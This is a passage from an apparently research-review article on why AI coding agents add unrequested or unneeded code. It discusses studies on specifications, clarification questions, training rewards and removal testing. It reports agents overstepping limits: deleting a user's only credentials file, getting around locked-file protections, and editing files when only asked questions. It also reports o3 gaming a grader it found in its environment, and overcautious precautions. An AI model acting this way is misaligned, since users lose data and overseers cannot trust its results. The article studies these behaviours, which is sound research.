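The participants formed three groups of 24. The first group could start prompting at once. The second first had to fill in a template covering the goal, inputs, outputs, acceptance criteria, constraints and assumptions. The third group's template also covered invariants (properties that must always hold), things the program must not do, edge cases, and rules for choosing between equally valid results. Onagh and Nayebi then ran 33 hidden tests on each program, each labelled with the kind of failure it was meant to detect.

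| Average result | No specification | Basic template | Full template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed tests, out of 33 | 21.54 | 19.67 | 11.38 |
| Failure rate: invariants | 92.71% | 85.42% | 31.46% |
| Failure rate: constraints | 76.49% | 71.06% | 51.36% |
| Failure rate: unsupported assumptions | 58.33% | 49.54% | 23.61% |
| Failure rate: edge cases | 48.15% | 47.92% | 31.02% |

The basic template made little difference, while the full one roughly halved the number of failures. The three groups clearly differed in a direct comparison. In a model that adjusted for the task, the difference between the first and third groups was statistically significant before correction for multiple comparisons but not after (p = 0.205). The extra planning may also have helped the third group regardless of what participants wrote down.

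The experiment shows that fuller specifications reduced omissions, such as constraints the program should have respected but didn't. It is less clear whether they reduced additions, because nobody counted added code. The closest measure is the rate of unsupported assumptions, which fell by about 60%. But an extra feature affects this measure only if it makes a test fail. If a program kept the lunch hour free unasked, a test would fail only if its expected output included a meeting at lunchtime. A program that printed an unrequested summary of the day could pass every test.

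The participants without a specification also overestimated how many tests their programs would pass, by about 23 percentage points, while those with the full template underestimated it by about 22 points. This fits the idea that a wrong guess is hard to notice when nobody has written down the correct behaviour. Listing the rules is not enough on its own, because participants with the full template put, on average, only 60% of the items they had specified into their prompts to the model.

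### When the limits are missing

A request can describe the task well without saying what the agent may change or delete. *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of stating those limits. In one scenario, the user asks an agent to tidy up a folder of five files. Two are rubbish, two belong to the project, and the fifth, `.env.old`, is the only copy of the credentials for a live system. A careful agent deletes the rubbish and asks about the rest. Three of the four agents in the paper's published illustration deleted the credentials as well.

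Researchers wrote 76 scenarios in two versions that were identical except for a block of text stating what the user had authorised. They then used fixed rules to check the record of each run for actions outside those limits. The largest statistical contrast came from running Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, with the Chinese model GLM-4.6. It overstepped in none of the scenarios with the block and in 13 of the 76 (17.1%) without it. With Anthropic's own Claude Sonnet 4.6, the rate was 3.9% with the block and 15.8% without it.

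This study measures actions rather than lines of code. An agent can delete a file without writing any code, or add a pointless function while staying within the file that the user told it to edit. The result is still relevant because the study kept the task the same and removed only the statement of limits, so it shows the effect of that gap under controlled conditions.

The size of the effect is less certain. Qu and colleagues chose the 76 scenarios by hand. When they also varied the wording, the files and other features across a larger set, the difference for GLM-4.6 shrank from 17.1 to 2.6 percentage points. The software around the model mattered more. In the larger benchmark of 500 scenarios, Claude Sonnet 4.6 overstepped in 27.7% of runs inside Claude Code but in 1.1% inside OpenHands, an agent that tends to ask before it continues.

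Lim and Neo (2026), in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, came closer to measuring unrequested code. They cut 100 real coding sessions partway through and had another model take over the user's role. In one scenario, the user asked only "how" and "why" questions, without requesting a change. Kimi K3 created, edited or deleted files in 31 of the 100 continuations, DeepSeek V4 Pro in 15 and GPT-5.6 Terra in 6. When one user asked how feasible a change would be, DeepSeek V4 Pro made the change and reported that it was feasible.

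In another continuation, the user asked about a better way to handle builds. Kimi K3 wrote in its reasoning trace, "This is a question, but it might be inviting a solution", and then edited the file, although the user had not asked for the edit.

The figures probably overstate how often the programs' behaviour changed. A person checked ten of the verdicts for this scenario and disagreed with three because the agent had changed only comments or documentation. Those three verdicts were still correct under Lim and Neo's rules, which counted any edited file.

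Lim and Neo also tested a written limit in a second scenario, where the agent needed to change a file that was locked against editing. The three models got around the lock, or tried to, in 87 to 94 of 100 continuations. After Lim and Neo added a project rule against editing locked files or changing their permissions, GPT-5.6 Terra and DeepSeek V4 Pro stopped entirely, but Kimi K3 still did it in 13 continuations. The missing rule therefore explains the behaviour well for two of the models. As with the instruction to preserve existing code in the over-editing experiments, one added sentence had a large effect, though not on every model.

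### A reason that only the trace preserves

The guess sometimes comes from a second model. *Adversarial Review* (Qiu and Gill, 2026) describes a system in which one agent writes the code, a second reviews it, and a third criticises the review. All three used Claude Sonnet 4.5. The system solved 75.2% of the real software problems in SWE-bench Verified, compared with 71.6% for a single agent, so the reviews were useful overall.

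They made things worse on astropy-14182, a problem from the astronomy library astropy. The user wanted a `header_rows` option for the code that writes tables in reStructuredText, a plain-text document format. A single agent wrote a 24-line patch that forwarded the new option to the existing code, and the patch passed the hidden tests.

The three-agent system produced a 32-line patch that added the option, removed an existing setting called `start_line`, and added a method called `read()`. The patch failed the hidden tests. The reason for adding `read()` may be unclear to someone who saw only the issue and the patch, because the issue was about writing tables and the method reads them.

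The record of the run contains evidence of why the method was written. During planning, the reviewer asked, "what if the user calls read() separately?" The critic did not reject the question as outside the task, and the main agent then wrote code to handle it. Because the question came before the code and from a separate agent, it is much better evidence of the reason than an explanation requested afterwards. The method was unrequested, but it is not hallucinated functionality as long as the record exists. It might have become a candidate if the developer had kept only the patch.

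Qiu and Gill treat the extra changes as scope creep, which seems a little harsh, because the fix that astropy's developers adopted also removes the fixed `start_line` and adds a `read()` method. The reviewer's question was apparently sensible, and the agent may simply have handled it badly.

### What questions achieve, and what they cost

An agent could avoid many guesses by asking the user. *Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) measured how much this helps. GPT-4o shortened the 500 problem descriptions in SWE-bench Verified, and agents either worked from the short version alone or could also question a simulated user who knew the full version. Asking improved the success rate by up to 74%, depending on the model. Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89% of its performance with the full description.

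However, the models almost never asked questions unless the instructions told them to. In a separate test, the agents received either a full or a shortened description and could choose whether to ask. When the instructions stressed that questions were critical to success, Claude Sonnet 4 failed to ask about 18% of the shortened descriptions and asked needlessly about 3% of the full ones. Qwen 3 Coder never asked. Under a milder instruction, the older Claude Sonnet 3.5 failed to ask about only 9% of the shortened descriptions but asked needlessly about 24% of the full ones.

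Questions also take time. Claude Sonnet 4 asked about four per task and needed 75 steps on average instead of 65. Qwen 3 Coder asked about six when the instructions required questions. A simulated user answers immediately and never gets annoyed, so questions probably take more time and patience with real users. Stack Overflow's designer instead repeatedly told the assistant to explain its understanding of the request and what it had just done. The designer considered that much supervision unsustainable on larger projects.

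Newer models still miss most of the important gaps. In *CONTRA*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.5 on ClarifyCodeBench, a set of 419 programming tasks from which annotators deleted one to three necessary details. Key questions are those that would recover a deleted detail, and GPT-5.5 asked only 15% of them when it could decide for itself. About 59% of the questions it did ask were key ones. An older method that looks for disagreements between sample programs found 37% of the key questions with GPT-5-mini, but only 14% of its questions were useful.

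CONTRA is a method for choosing better questions. It collects many possible questions and discards those that are irrelevant or that the request already answers. For each remaining question, the model writes two plausible answers and three programs for each. The method runs all six programs on the same set of at least seven inputs. It keeps the question if, on some input, at least two programs for one answer agree on an output and at least two for the other answer agree on a different one. This is a practical version of Yang and colleagues' definition, since it searches for an input on which the two readings produce different outputs.

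With CONTRA, GPT-5.5 asked 37% of the key questions, and half of its questions were useful. That is a clear improvement, but it still misses most of the key questions and requires six programs for every question that reaches this stage. More reasoning is not an easy substitute, because on ClarifyCodeBench it made the models' code more accurate but barely improved their ability to spot gaps. Their performance also fell sharply when a task had several gaps.

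When an agent asks about a gap also matters. Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, studied agents on long tasks and found that questions about the goal lost nearly all their value after the first 10% of the work, while questions about the inputs stayed useful until about halfway. After the midpoint, asking any kind of question led to worse results than never asking. An agent that first notices a gap while writing the code may therefore be too late for a question to help.

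These studies measure whether agents recover missing details or solve more tasks, not how much unrequested code they write. An answer from the user can correct a wrong guess about the file format, but it may not stop the model from adding a rule about old reports, because nobody would think to ask about one.

### The case for guessing

Some unrequested code is competent work, because users often want sensible behaviour that they did not mention. Someone who says "save the report" would probably be irritated by ten questions, and much more irritated if the program erased last month's report. A careful human programmer would protect the old file without asking.

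The specification experiment supports this view. Onagh and Nayebi based their hidden tests partly on "plausible domain rules", so a program could fail for not following a rule that nobody had stated. People did not write everything down even when they had the full template. These participants had studied requirements and had to list edge cases and prohibited behaviour, but they still produced programs that failed more than 11 of the 33 tests on average.

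A reasonable policy is to guess when any sensible option would do and ask when the user probably has a preference. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) applies this policy by instructing the agent to rate its uncertainty about the request from 0 to 1, where 0 means that the request settles every detail and 0.5 means that the user probably has an unstated preference. The agent must consider whether a real user would be satisfied with any valid option for each open detail. It must ask if its uncertainty rating is above a chosen threshold.

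For "save the report", the temporary file would easily pass this test, because hardly anyone objects to protection against a crash, while deleting old reports would fail it. But the model has to make this judgement itself, and GPT-5.5's record on key questions suggests that models often fail to recognise when they need to ask.

A good guess can also cause trouble later if nobody knows it was a guess. The user may be happy with the model's choice to round amounts to two decimal places. Two years later, a maintainer who needs a third decimal place has to find out whether an accounting rule requires two. A short note written with the code, which some tools can now record automatically, would have answered that question without bothering the user.

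## How training and generation produce code without a purpose

Gaps in a request explain only part of the unrequested code that models write. The bugs in Zhu and colleagues' benchmark needed a change of only one or two lines, but models also added input checks and plot legends. Goel and colleagues found that agents write most unneeded code while constructing the fix itself, so leftover debugging code is not a major cause. The other explanations concern the model's training examples and rewards, the way it generates text, and the material in its context.

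For some of these explanations, researchers changed the suspected cause and the code changed too. Others are supported only by correlation, and several are still conjecture. The experiments mostly measured over-editing or needless precautions, not hallucinated functionality itself.

### Code that usually appears together

In the first stage of training, a model learns to predict the next token in a large collection of text and code. It therefore learns which pieces of code tend to appear together. Code that opens a file often checks first that the file exists, and code that contacts a server often has a retry loop. Once the model has written one piece, it is likely to write the other, whether or not the program needs it.

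This could explain the slash replacement in `toHeaderValue`. Programs that percent-encode a name for a download header also have a reason to remove slashes from it. If the two steps often occur together in the training data, a model asked for the encoding could add the replacement too. The padding branch could have the same explanation, because code that writes bytes in hexadecimal usually pads single digits. The original programs' reason for combining these steps may not apply to the new program.

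Public code may also be a poor guide to how much checking a private function needs. A library's author cannot know who will call a function, so checking for many kinds of bad input makes sense. A function whose only caller has already checked the data needs much less checking.

For any particular line, this explanation is conjecture. Testing it would require counting how often the two steps occur together in the training data and, ideally, retraining the model without those examples. The published evidence is much more general and concerns mistakes rather than added functionality. In *A Deep Dive Into Large Language Model Code Generation Mistakes*, Chen, Yu and colleagues (2024) cite earlier work that attributed simple bugs in generated code to poor training data. In *LLM Hallucinations in Practical Code Generation*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) examined the output of six models and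 listed training data quality as one of four potential causes, but they did not change the data to see whether the output changed.

### How one unlikely token can become a feature

The software that runs a model does not always choose the most likely token. It usually picks at random according to the model's probabilities, so a token with a 3% chance appears about three times in a hundred. The chosen token then becomes part of the text from which the model predicts the rest. For a request c and a program with tokens y₁ to yₘ, the probability of the whole program is a product in which every factor depends on the tokens before it:

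P(program | c) = P(y₁ | c) × P(y₂ | c, y₁) × … × P(yₘ | c, y₁, …, yₘ₋₁)

Suppose a user asks for a function that turns text into a date. The obvious first line defines `parse_date(text)`. Occasionally the model writes `parse_date(text, strict=False)` instead, because many parsers have such an option. The probabilities in this example are invented:

| What the model writes | Chance, given the previous steps | Chance of everything so far |
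|---|---|---|
| The parameter `strict` | 3% | 3% |
| A branch that rejects unusual formats if `strict` is on | 90% | 2.7% |
| An error message for rejected dates | 80% | 2.2% |
| A test of strict mode | 70% | 1.5% |

Only about one program in 66 has the whole feature, but once the parameter is there, the other three pieces follow with probability 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7, or about 50%. If no piece ever appears without the ones before it, the last column also gives how often each piece occurs overall. If the four pieces were chosen independently at those frequencies, they would appear together in only about one program in four million.

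The result looks deliberate to a maintainer, who finds a parameter, a branch that uses it, a clear message and a passing test, all consistent with each other. The model wrote the branch because of the parameter, and the message and test because of the branch, but the parameter came from a random draw. The model's own test would even make the branch count as needed, as could happen with the slash replacement.

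The arithmetic shows how this could happen, but the idea that unneeded features commonly arise this way is conjecture. The model may have represented a strict mode internally before it wrote the first line, in which case the parameter was an early sign of the feature and not its origin. One could test this by deleting the parameter after the model writes the first line, then having the model continue from there many times. If strict checks still appeared, the parameter did not produce them.

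The closest experiment changed a whole reasoning trace rather than a single token. In *PreciseCoder*, Zhan, Chai and colleagues (2026) trained a version of Qwen3.5-9B to repair bugs with small edits. They then prefilled the original model's answer with the trained version's reasoning traces, as if the original model had written them, and had it write the repairs without further reasoning. Its average edit fell from 13.7 to 6.5 lines, and the share of repairs that passed rose from 41.2% to 58.3%.

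That intervention is evidence that earlier text in an answer strongly affects the code after it. However, a reasoning trace contains far more information than one parameter, often including the location of the bug, so the result doesn't measure how often a single unlikely token leads to an unneeded feature.

### Rewards for passing tests

After the first stage, developers commonly train coding models with reinforcement learning, using tests to score the models' attempts. In the simplest version, an attempt scores 1 if it passes and 0 if it fails. One repair of a bug might change a single operator, while another makes the same change and adds a 30-token input check. If both pass, training reinforces them equally.

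The longer repair may even have an advantage. Suppose that short repairs pass 50% of the time and longer ones 55%, because an extra check sometimes handles an input in the hidden tests. Their average rewards are then 0.50 and 0.55, so training favours the longer style. *Teaching Agents to Code Reliably* (2026) makes this incentive explicit by instructing an agent to prepare for many unlisted inputs "because the hidden tests probe exactly those", though it also instructs the agent to keep the guards minimal.

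A penalty for excess edits can reverse the preference. Suppose the reward for a passing repair is reduced by half its excess edit distance. With an excess of 0.37, as in the earlier example of a 30-token check, the longer repair receives 1 − 0.5 × 0.37 = 0.815 when it passes. Its average reward falls to 0.55 × 0.815, or about 0.45, while the short repair still averages 0.50.

### Training with and without a penalty

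Ke, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *QiMeng-PRepair*, tested this idea directly. They had models insert bugs into correct programs, kept a varied selection, and discarded any program that still passed its tests. This gave them 10,242 exercises in Python and 11,200 in Verilog, a language for designing digital circuits. They then trained two sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder with two different rewards but the same exercises, number of steps and settings. One reward depended only on correctness. The other was:

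R = 1 − T × β × P for a correct repair, and R = 0 for an incorrect one

The model attempts each exercise several times. T is 1 if enough attempts are correct and 0 otherwise, so the penalty applies only when the model can already solve the exercise fairly reliably. P lies between 0 and 1 and depends on how many lines a repair changes compared with the other correct attempts. A repair of average size has a P of 0.5, and one that is two standard deviations larger has a P of 0.88. The coefficient β sets the penalty's strength.

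In the main Python run of the 7-billion-parameter model, β was only 0.05, so a correct repair of average size received a reward of 0.975 and the much larger one received 0.956. This small difference can still affect training because the method compares each attempt with the rest of its group and rescales the differences. If every attempt passes, they all receive the same correctness reward, and only the penalty determines which ones training reinforces.

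In each cell of the results below, the first figure is the share of repairs that passed, and the second is the share that passed and changed no more than the reference repair did.

| Model and language | Before training | Correctness only | With the edit penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3B, Python | 53.8% / 33.7% | 80.5% / 34.3% | 79.1% / 68.0% |
| 7B, Python | 86.3% / 60.7% | 89.8% / 47.4% | 91.2% / 81.6% |
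| 3B, Verilog | 45.9% / 34.1% | 47.9% / 18.6% | 52.6% / 37.4% |
| 7B, Verilog | 57.4% / 36.7% | 68.4% / 8.5% | 68.7% / 68.1% |

The last row shows the largest contrast. After training on correctness alone, only about one in eight passing repairs was as small as the reference. With the penalty, nearly all of them were, and the pass rate was no lower. Because the experiment changed only the reward, this is good evidence that rewards affect over-editing. Zhu and colleagues also reduced excess edits with a similar penalty.

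One exercise was a function that rounds a number to the nearest integer, with halves rounded away from zero. The function had two rounding operations swapped. The model trained on correctness alone rewrote the function, and its version lost the original's handling of empty text and rounded −14.5 to −14 instead of −15. The model trained with the penalty only swapped the two operations back.

Results for newer models are less dramatic. Zhan and colleagues trained three Qwen models to fix single-line bugs and compared several rewards, including Ke and colleagues' penalty. Zhan and colleagues' own reward gives two thirds of the weight to the test result and one third to a score for precise edits. To calculate that score, they put the model's change for a bug into an otherwise correct program, run the tests, and find the smallest part of the change that still repairs the bug. Changed lines outside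 that part lower the score if they exceed a small allowance.

| Model | Before training | Tests only | Penalty for edit size | Score for precise edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B | 36.5%, 15.3 lines | 55.1%, 13.8 lines | 53.3%, 3.7 lines | 55.3%, 3.0 lines |
| 9B | 41.2%, 13.7 lines | 63.9%, 11.9 lines | 59.3%, 3.5 lines | 62.5%, 3.0 lines |
| 27B | 72.9%, 7.4 lines | 76.3%, 7.9 lines | 77.3%, 2.7 lines | 79.3%, 2.6 lines |

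The percentages are pass rates, and the other figures are the average number of edited lines. Training on tests alone made edits slightly smaller for two of the models and slightly larger for the third. But the share of edited lines that were necessary for the repair fell for all three, for example from 49.8% to 43.2% for the largest. The size penalty also worked well, although the two smaller models made fewer correct repairs with it.

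Zhan and colleagues also asked the models to fix programs that were already correct. The 4B model left 30.6% of them unchanged before training, 19.3% after training on tests alone, and 48.0% after training with the score for precise edits. The request partly explains the edits, since "fix this" implies that something is wrong. But the models received the same kind of request throughout, so the reward also affected how often they altered working code.

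### Learning restraint from examples

Like reinforcement learning, supervised fine-tuning can change this behaviour. It trains a model to reproduce given answers. In *PAFT*, Yang, Jin and colleagues (2026) used it with 1,535 pairs of faulty and corrected programs. Ordinary fine-tuning gives every token of the corrected program the same weight, whether it is new or copied from the faulty one.

PAFT doubles the weight of the copied tokens. If a correction has 100 tokens and 90 of them are copies, those 90 account for 180/190, or about 95%, of the total weight instead of 90%. Training therefore penalizes the model more for failing to preserve the original code. The method also presents small corrections before large ones and includes the request in the training loss.

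The researchers tested DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B on Defects4J, a collection of real bugs from Java projects:

| Training | Repairs that pass | Average characters changed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.8% | 142.9 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 6.1% | 93.5 |
| PAFT without extra weight on copied tokens | 8.3% | 111.2 |
| PAFT with double weight | 10.1% | 80.7 |
| PAFT with four times the weight | 8.2% | 106.9 |

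Comparing PAFT with and without the extra weight isolates the weight's effect, so this is also evidence from intervention. More weight was not always better, perhaps because the model then learned too little about the tokens it had to change. The last column covers only the bugs that each version repaired, so some of the difference may reflect which bugs those were.

In one of these bugs, a loop stopped at the first unsuitable item instead of skipping it. The model with ordinary fine-tuning fixed this but also added a check for missing or empty text, which the repair did not need. The PAFT model only changed `break` to `continue`.

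PAFT does not use a reward, so it tests the broader argument that models preserve more code when training gives them a stronger signal to do so. The results for ordinary fine-tuning also show that models learn editing habits from examples. This makes the explanation based on common patterns more plausible, although it doesn't link any particular unneeded line to the training data.

### Do models fear exceptions?

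When an operation fails, many programming languages raise an exception, which stops the program unless some code catches it. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy (2025) complained that language models were "mortally terrified of exceptions" and suspected that reinforcement learning was responsible. The forum post *Beware LLMs’ pathological guardrailing* suggests why, using the example of a function that reads a number from a database and, if the query fails, logs a warning and returns 0. A crash would fail a test, but returning 0 might pass it. The rest of the program then can't distinguish a real zero from a lost connection, which could be disastrous if the number is a price.

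Models often take needless precautions. *ParanoiaEval* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) contains 200 pairs of programming tasks, and the two tasks in each pair differ by one fact. For instance, the project may show that lost data can easily be regenerated, which makes a backup unnecessary. Even when such a fact was visible, the eight models took unnecessary precautions, including repeated checks, backups and protective code, in 11.2% to 58.7% of runs, depending on the setup. Models that completed more tasks did not reliably take fewer unnecessary precautions.

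However, models also leave out error handling that a program needs:

- *A Preliminary Study on the Robustness of Code Generation* (2025) rated 43.1% of the code from four older models as less robust than human code, often because checks were missing.
- *Is Vibe Coding the Future?* (2026) found error handling in only 3.3% of scripts by GPT-4o-Mini and 23.3% of those by Claude 3.5 Haiku.
- In *Last Secure Code Benchmark* (2026), security experts examined 20 failed attempts by each of six newer models. Kimi K3 tended to omit any defence that the specification did not spell out.

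By contrast, *AppForge* (2025) includes an Android program in which GPT-5 added null checks and several fallbacks beyond the basic requirements. Older and newer models differ in far more than their reinforcement learning, so this contrast is weak support for Karpathy's suspicion. The models also don't seem to guard against failure consistently, since they often put protective code in the wrong places.

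*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) came closer to testing the role of reinforcement learning. The researchers took four versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one training run and trained copies of each on invented documents. Some copies learned that the automatic grader preferred code that catches errors, while another authority, such as the users, preferred code that fails immediately. Others learned the opposite. The researchers then compared how often the two sets of copies wrote code that catches errors in new programs.

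They repeated this for two harmless style choices, which kind of quotation mark to use and how to build a list. On average across all three choices and 14 sets of tasks, later versions followed the grader's supposed preference more strongly than earlier ones. The gaps between other authorities, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, changed much less.

Reinforcement learning seems to have made o3's coding style depend more on what it believed the grader rewarded. This is not evidence that the real grader rewarded catching errors, or that o3 caught more of them as training went on. If o3 believed that the grader penalized error handling, it would probably write less of it. The claim that reinforcement learning makes models write excessive exception handling is therefore still conjecture, though the incentive is plausible.

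Tests are also unlikely to discourage needless error handling. *Test Coverage Analysis of Agentic Pull Requests* (2026) examined 4,882 sets of changes that agents submitted to software projects. Tests most consistently missed error-handling code, with miss rates of up to 86% in Java and 81% in Python. A handler that no test triggers doesn't lower a pass-or-fail reward, and one that hides a crash may help the code pass.

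Human preferences might have a similar effect. Model developers often train a reward model to predict which of two answers people would prefer, then use its predictions as rewards. If the raters preferred code that looked thorough, models would learn to write longer and more defensive programs. This too is conjecture, and software developers seem to dislike unnecessary precautions in finished work. In a follow-up study by Luo and colleagues with 20 developers, such precautions lowered satisfaction by 1.27 points on a five-point scale.

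Yang and colleagues likewise found that three annotators usually preferred repairs with fewer changed characters, but their instructions were to avoid unnecessary modifications. Neither study reproduces the situation of a rater quickly comparing two unfamiliar programs. An extra check may appeal more to such a rater than to the developer who has to maintain it.

### Material from the surrounding code and conversation

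A model's input often contains much more than the current request. It may include neighbouring files, earlier versions of the program and ideas the user has since abandoned. For example, a user might ask for a spreadsheet export, change their mind, and later find that a new function still accepts a column separator. The parameter would be left over from the old request and have no use in the finished program.

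Højmark and colleagues published a case from the o3 training run in which a model found a file called `grader.py` in its working environment and saw that it checked for a certain string-parsing pattern. The model then added that pattern to its program, although it was unrelated to the task. The grader file caused the model to write the parsing code, but the code did nothing useful for the user. The researchers chose this example for illustration, so it doesn't show how common the behaviour is.

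People usually add a line of code because they want its effect. A model may write a line because of a random draw, because similar code in its training data often included it, because training rewarded such lines on earlier tasks, or because of a leftover sentence in the conversation. Any of these can produce a line that has no use in the current program. Poisoned training data and malicious instructions hidden in files can also produce unexplained code, though an attacker may have a purpose for it.

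Experiments provide evidence that material in the context can change how a model edits. Besides running the prefill experiment, Zhan and colleagues included their small model's reasoning traces in the request to GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-5.6 Sol's average edit fell from 4.1 to 3.6 lines, and the share of edited lines that the repair needed rose from 61.5% to 66.1%. The traces made these edits more precise. Surrounding code may often make edits worse by contributing unneeded features, but this is conjecture.

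Zhang and colleagues described almost the opposite problem in models from 2024 and earlier, which tended to write self-contained code instead of using the project's existing functions. Newer models that follow a project's conventions more closely may avoid that mistake but copy details that don't belong in the new code.

The slash replacement in `toHeaderValue` may be such a detail. The programmer could search the project for another function that replaces slashes. Finding one would suggest where the line came from, but it would show that the line has a purpose only if the old function's reason for replacing slashes also applied to the new header.

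## Testing whether code is needed by removing it

Someone who finds code without a known purpose can delete it and see whether anything breaks. Goel and colleagues did this systematically for thousands of patches by coding agents. Their method, Delta Residue Attribution, also identifies the step in the agent's work that produced each piece of code. The method tests whether code is needed, not whether anyone can establish a reason for it.

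### How the method works

The method starts from the record of a successful run, which lists everything the agent did:

1. Replay the agent's edits on the original files and note which step last wrote each line. The researchers discarded runs whose replay did not exactly reproduce the submitted patch, about 3% of those on SWE-bench Verified.
2. Split the patch into units. A unit is a block of neighbouring changed lines in one file. Two blocks with at most one unchanged line between them count as a single unit, and so does a whole new file.
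3. Trace each unit to the latest step that wrote or deleted any of its lines. Fixed rules and a language model, GPT-6.1 Sol, then label that step by its role, such as reproducing the bug, trying out an idea, writing the fix or revising it.
4. Revert one unit, leave the rest of the patch in place, and run the task's tests, which fail if the unit is needed. Restore it and repeat this for every other unit.

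The necessity precision of a patch is the share of its units that are needed:

NP = needed units / all units

Goel and colleagues mainly report this score for code units alone. SWE-bench replaces the test files before it checks a patch, so reverting an agent's changes to those files can't affect the result.

Their worked example is an invented bug report about a function called `parse_date`, which is unrelated to the strict-mode example above. The function should return `None` for empty text but raises an error instead. The agent's patch has four units:

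| Unit | Step that wrote it | Tests without the unit |
|---|---|---|
| Check of the input's type | Trying out an idea | Pass |
| Debugging message in the log | Trying out an idea | Pass |
| Fix for empty text | Writing the fix | Fail |
| New name for a local variable | Revising the fix | Pass |

Only one of the four units is needed, so the necessity precision is 1/4. Two of the three unneeded units are left over from debugging. The agent also wrote a script to reproduce the error but deleted the script before submitting, so the patch doesn't contain it.

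### How much code was unneeded

Goel and colleagues applied the method to 7,660 successful runs by 18 models, all using the agent GitHub Copilot CLI. In 6,728 of the runs, the agent solved a problem from SWE-bench Verified. The other 932 runs used tasks from DeepSWE, a collection of longer ones in five programming languages where the agent has to build a feature.

In its SWE-bench Verified patches, the median model changed 2.33 times as many lines as the human developers had, but most of the difference was in tests. Outside test files, the ratio was 1.09. The researchers grouped all test edits and unneeded units as "extra edits", of which 61% were tests, 21% code and 13% documentation.

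On average, 11% of a patch's code units were unneeded. This average gives every patch the same weight, and more than half of the patches had only one unit. Such a patch automatically counts as having no unneeded code, because removing its only unit removes the whole fix. Across all patches, 3,987 of about 15,190 units (26%) were unneeded. This higher figure is more relevant to a maintainer who wonders whether the program needs a particular block of an agent's code.

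### Leftovers or part of the fix?

The `parse_date` patch was unusual. Of the 3,987 unneeded code units, steps that wrote a fix produced 83%, steps that revised one produced 11%, and debugging steps produced only 154, or about 4%.

Agents wrote about 86% of all the code units in fix steps, so the share of unneeded units from those steps is roughly what one would expect. It doesn't mean that agents are especially wasteful when they write a fix. Code from debugging steps was more likely to be unneeded (about 37%, compared with 25% for fix steps), but very little of it survived into the final patches. The method may also miss some leftover debugging code, since it attributes a unit to the fix if the agent first wrote it while debugging and later changed a single line.

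*TRIM* (Mathai, Maniatis and colleagues, 2026) seems to reach the opposite conclusion. It attributes unneeded code to the agent's search for a solution, which leaves code from abandoned ideas in the patch. In one repair of the Linux kernel, an agent changed 21 lines over three attempts, and only three lines from the last attempt were needed.

The disagreement is partly about labels. Mathai and colleagues count an abandoned first attempt as a leftover, but Goel and colleagues would probably label it as writing the fix if the agent meant it as a solution at the time.

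The TRIM results also suggest that abandoned attempts account for only some of the unneeded code. TRIM first tries removing whole attempts (all the edits between two test runs), then all remaining edits to one file, and finally single edits. On Linux kernel bugs, removing whole attempts shortened the patches of four agents by 5.6% to 17.4%, while the full procedure shortened them by 17.9% to 32.9%. Much of the removable code therefore came from attempts that also contributed something the repair needed.

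### What the unneeded code does

Removing code may change what a program does even if the tests still pass. Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025), in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, had a language model write extra tests to find differences in behavior between agents' patches and the developers' patches. They found such differences in 29.6% of the patches that three older agents had written and that had passed the tests of SWE-bench Verified.

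One of these patches was for SymPy, a mathematics library. SymPy has a check that rejects points with imaginary coordinates, but in one mode the check also rejected ordinary points. The agent turned the check off in that mode, so SymPy accepted invalid points too. The benchmark's tests still passed. A removal experiment with the same tests would have classified the check as unneeded in that mode, although it protects the library from bad data.

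Goel and colleagues used a similar technique to examine unneeded units. GPT-6.1 Sol read the problem description and the lines that reverting a unit would change, then wrote short scripts (probes) to run the affected code on various inputs. The researchers ran the probes on the full patch, the patch without the unit, and the developer's patch. As a control, they probed 112 units that the tests had shown to be needed, and the probes detected a change in all of them.

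Of the 3,559 unneeded units probed, 3,151 (89%) changed the program's behaviour, for example by raising or suppressing an error on some inputs. This figure depends somewhat on which model writes the probes. On a sample of 388 units, Claude Opus 5.5 found changes in 81% and GPT-6.1 Sol in 89%.

The developer's patch helps to interpret these changes:

| Where the unit makes a difference, the developer's patch behaves | Share of probed units |
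|---|---|
| like the agent's patch without the unit | 44.6% |
| like the agent's full patch | 35.5% |
| like neither | 4.7% |
| sometimes like one, sometimes like the other | 3.7% |
| (the probes found no difference) | 11.5% |

In the second row, the developer had made the same change in behaviour, so the benchmark's tests probably didn't cover something useful. The 1,586 units in the first row are the closest to unrequested code, because they change the program in a way that neither the tests nor the developer's solution required. There was about one such unit for every four patches.

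Goel and colleagues call these changes unrequested, but they compared them with the developer's solution rather than the request, and a developer can overlook something that the request implies. Nobody examined whether there was an identifiable reason for the code either, so the 44.6% is not a rate of hallucinated functionality.

### Are human developers any better?

Goel and colleagues also tested the developers' patches by removal, to find out how much of this was specific to agents. Judged by the task tests alone, 434 of the developers' 1,317 code units (33%) were unneeded. That share is surprisingly high for code that people wrote deliberately and others accepted, which suggests that the tests are too weak to establish whether code is needed.

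The researchers therefore used the probes to build a stronger oracle, which also counts a unit as needed if the developer's patch shares the behaviour the unit adds. This reclassified 363 of the developers' 434 unneeded units as needed, leaving 71, or about 5% of the total. Goel and colleagues give the remaining share as 3%, which matches the average per patch. Averaged the same way, the share was 13.6% with the task tests alone.

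The comparison between agents and developers depends on which oracle one uses:

| A unit counts as needed if | Agents' average NP | Developers' average NP |
|---|---|---|
| the task tests fail without it | 0.887 | 0.864 |
| the tests fail, or the developer's patch shares its behaviour | 0.925 | 0.970 |
| the tests fail, or it changes behaviour at all | 0.978 | 0.970 |

Agents do slightly better than developers when measured by the task tests, clearly worse when measured by the stronger oracle, and slightly better when any change in behaviour counts.

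The stronger oracle favours developers by design. It counts any unit in the developer's patch that changes behaviour as needed, but counts such a unit in an agent's patch only if the developer's patch makes the same change. The most lenient oracle has the opposite flaw, because it would count an unrequested feature as needed just because it changes behaviour. None of the three oracles settles whether agents or developers write more pointless code.

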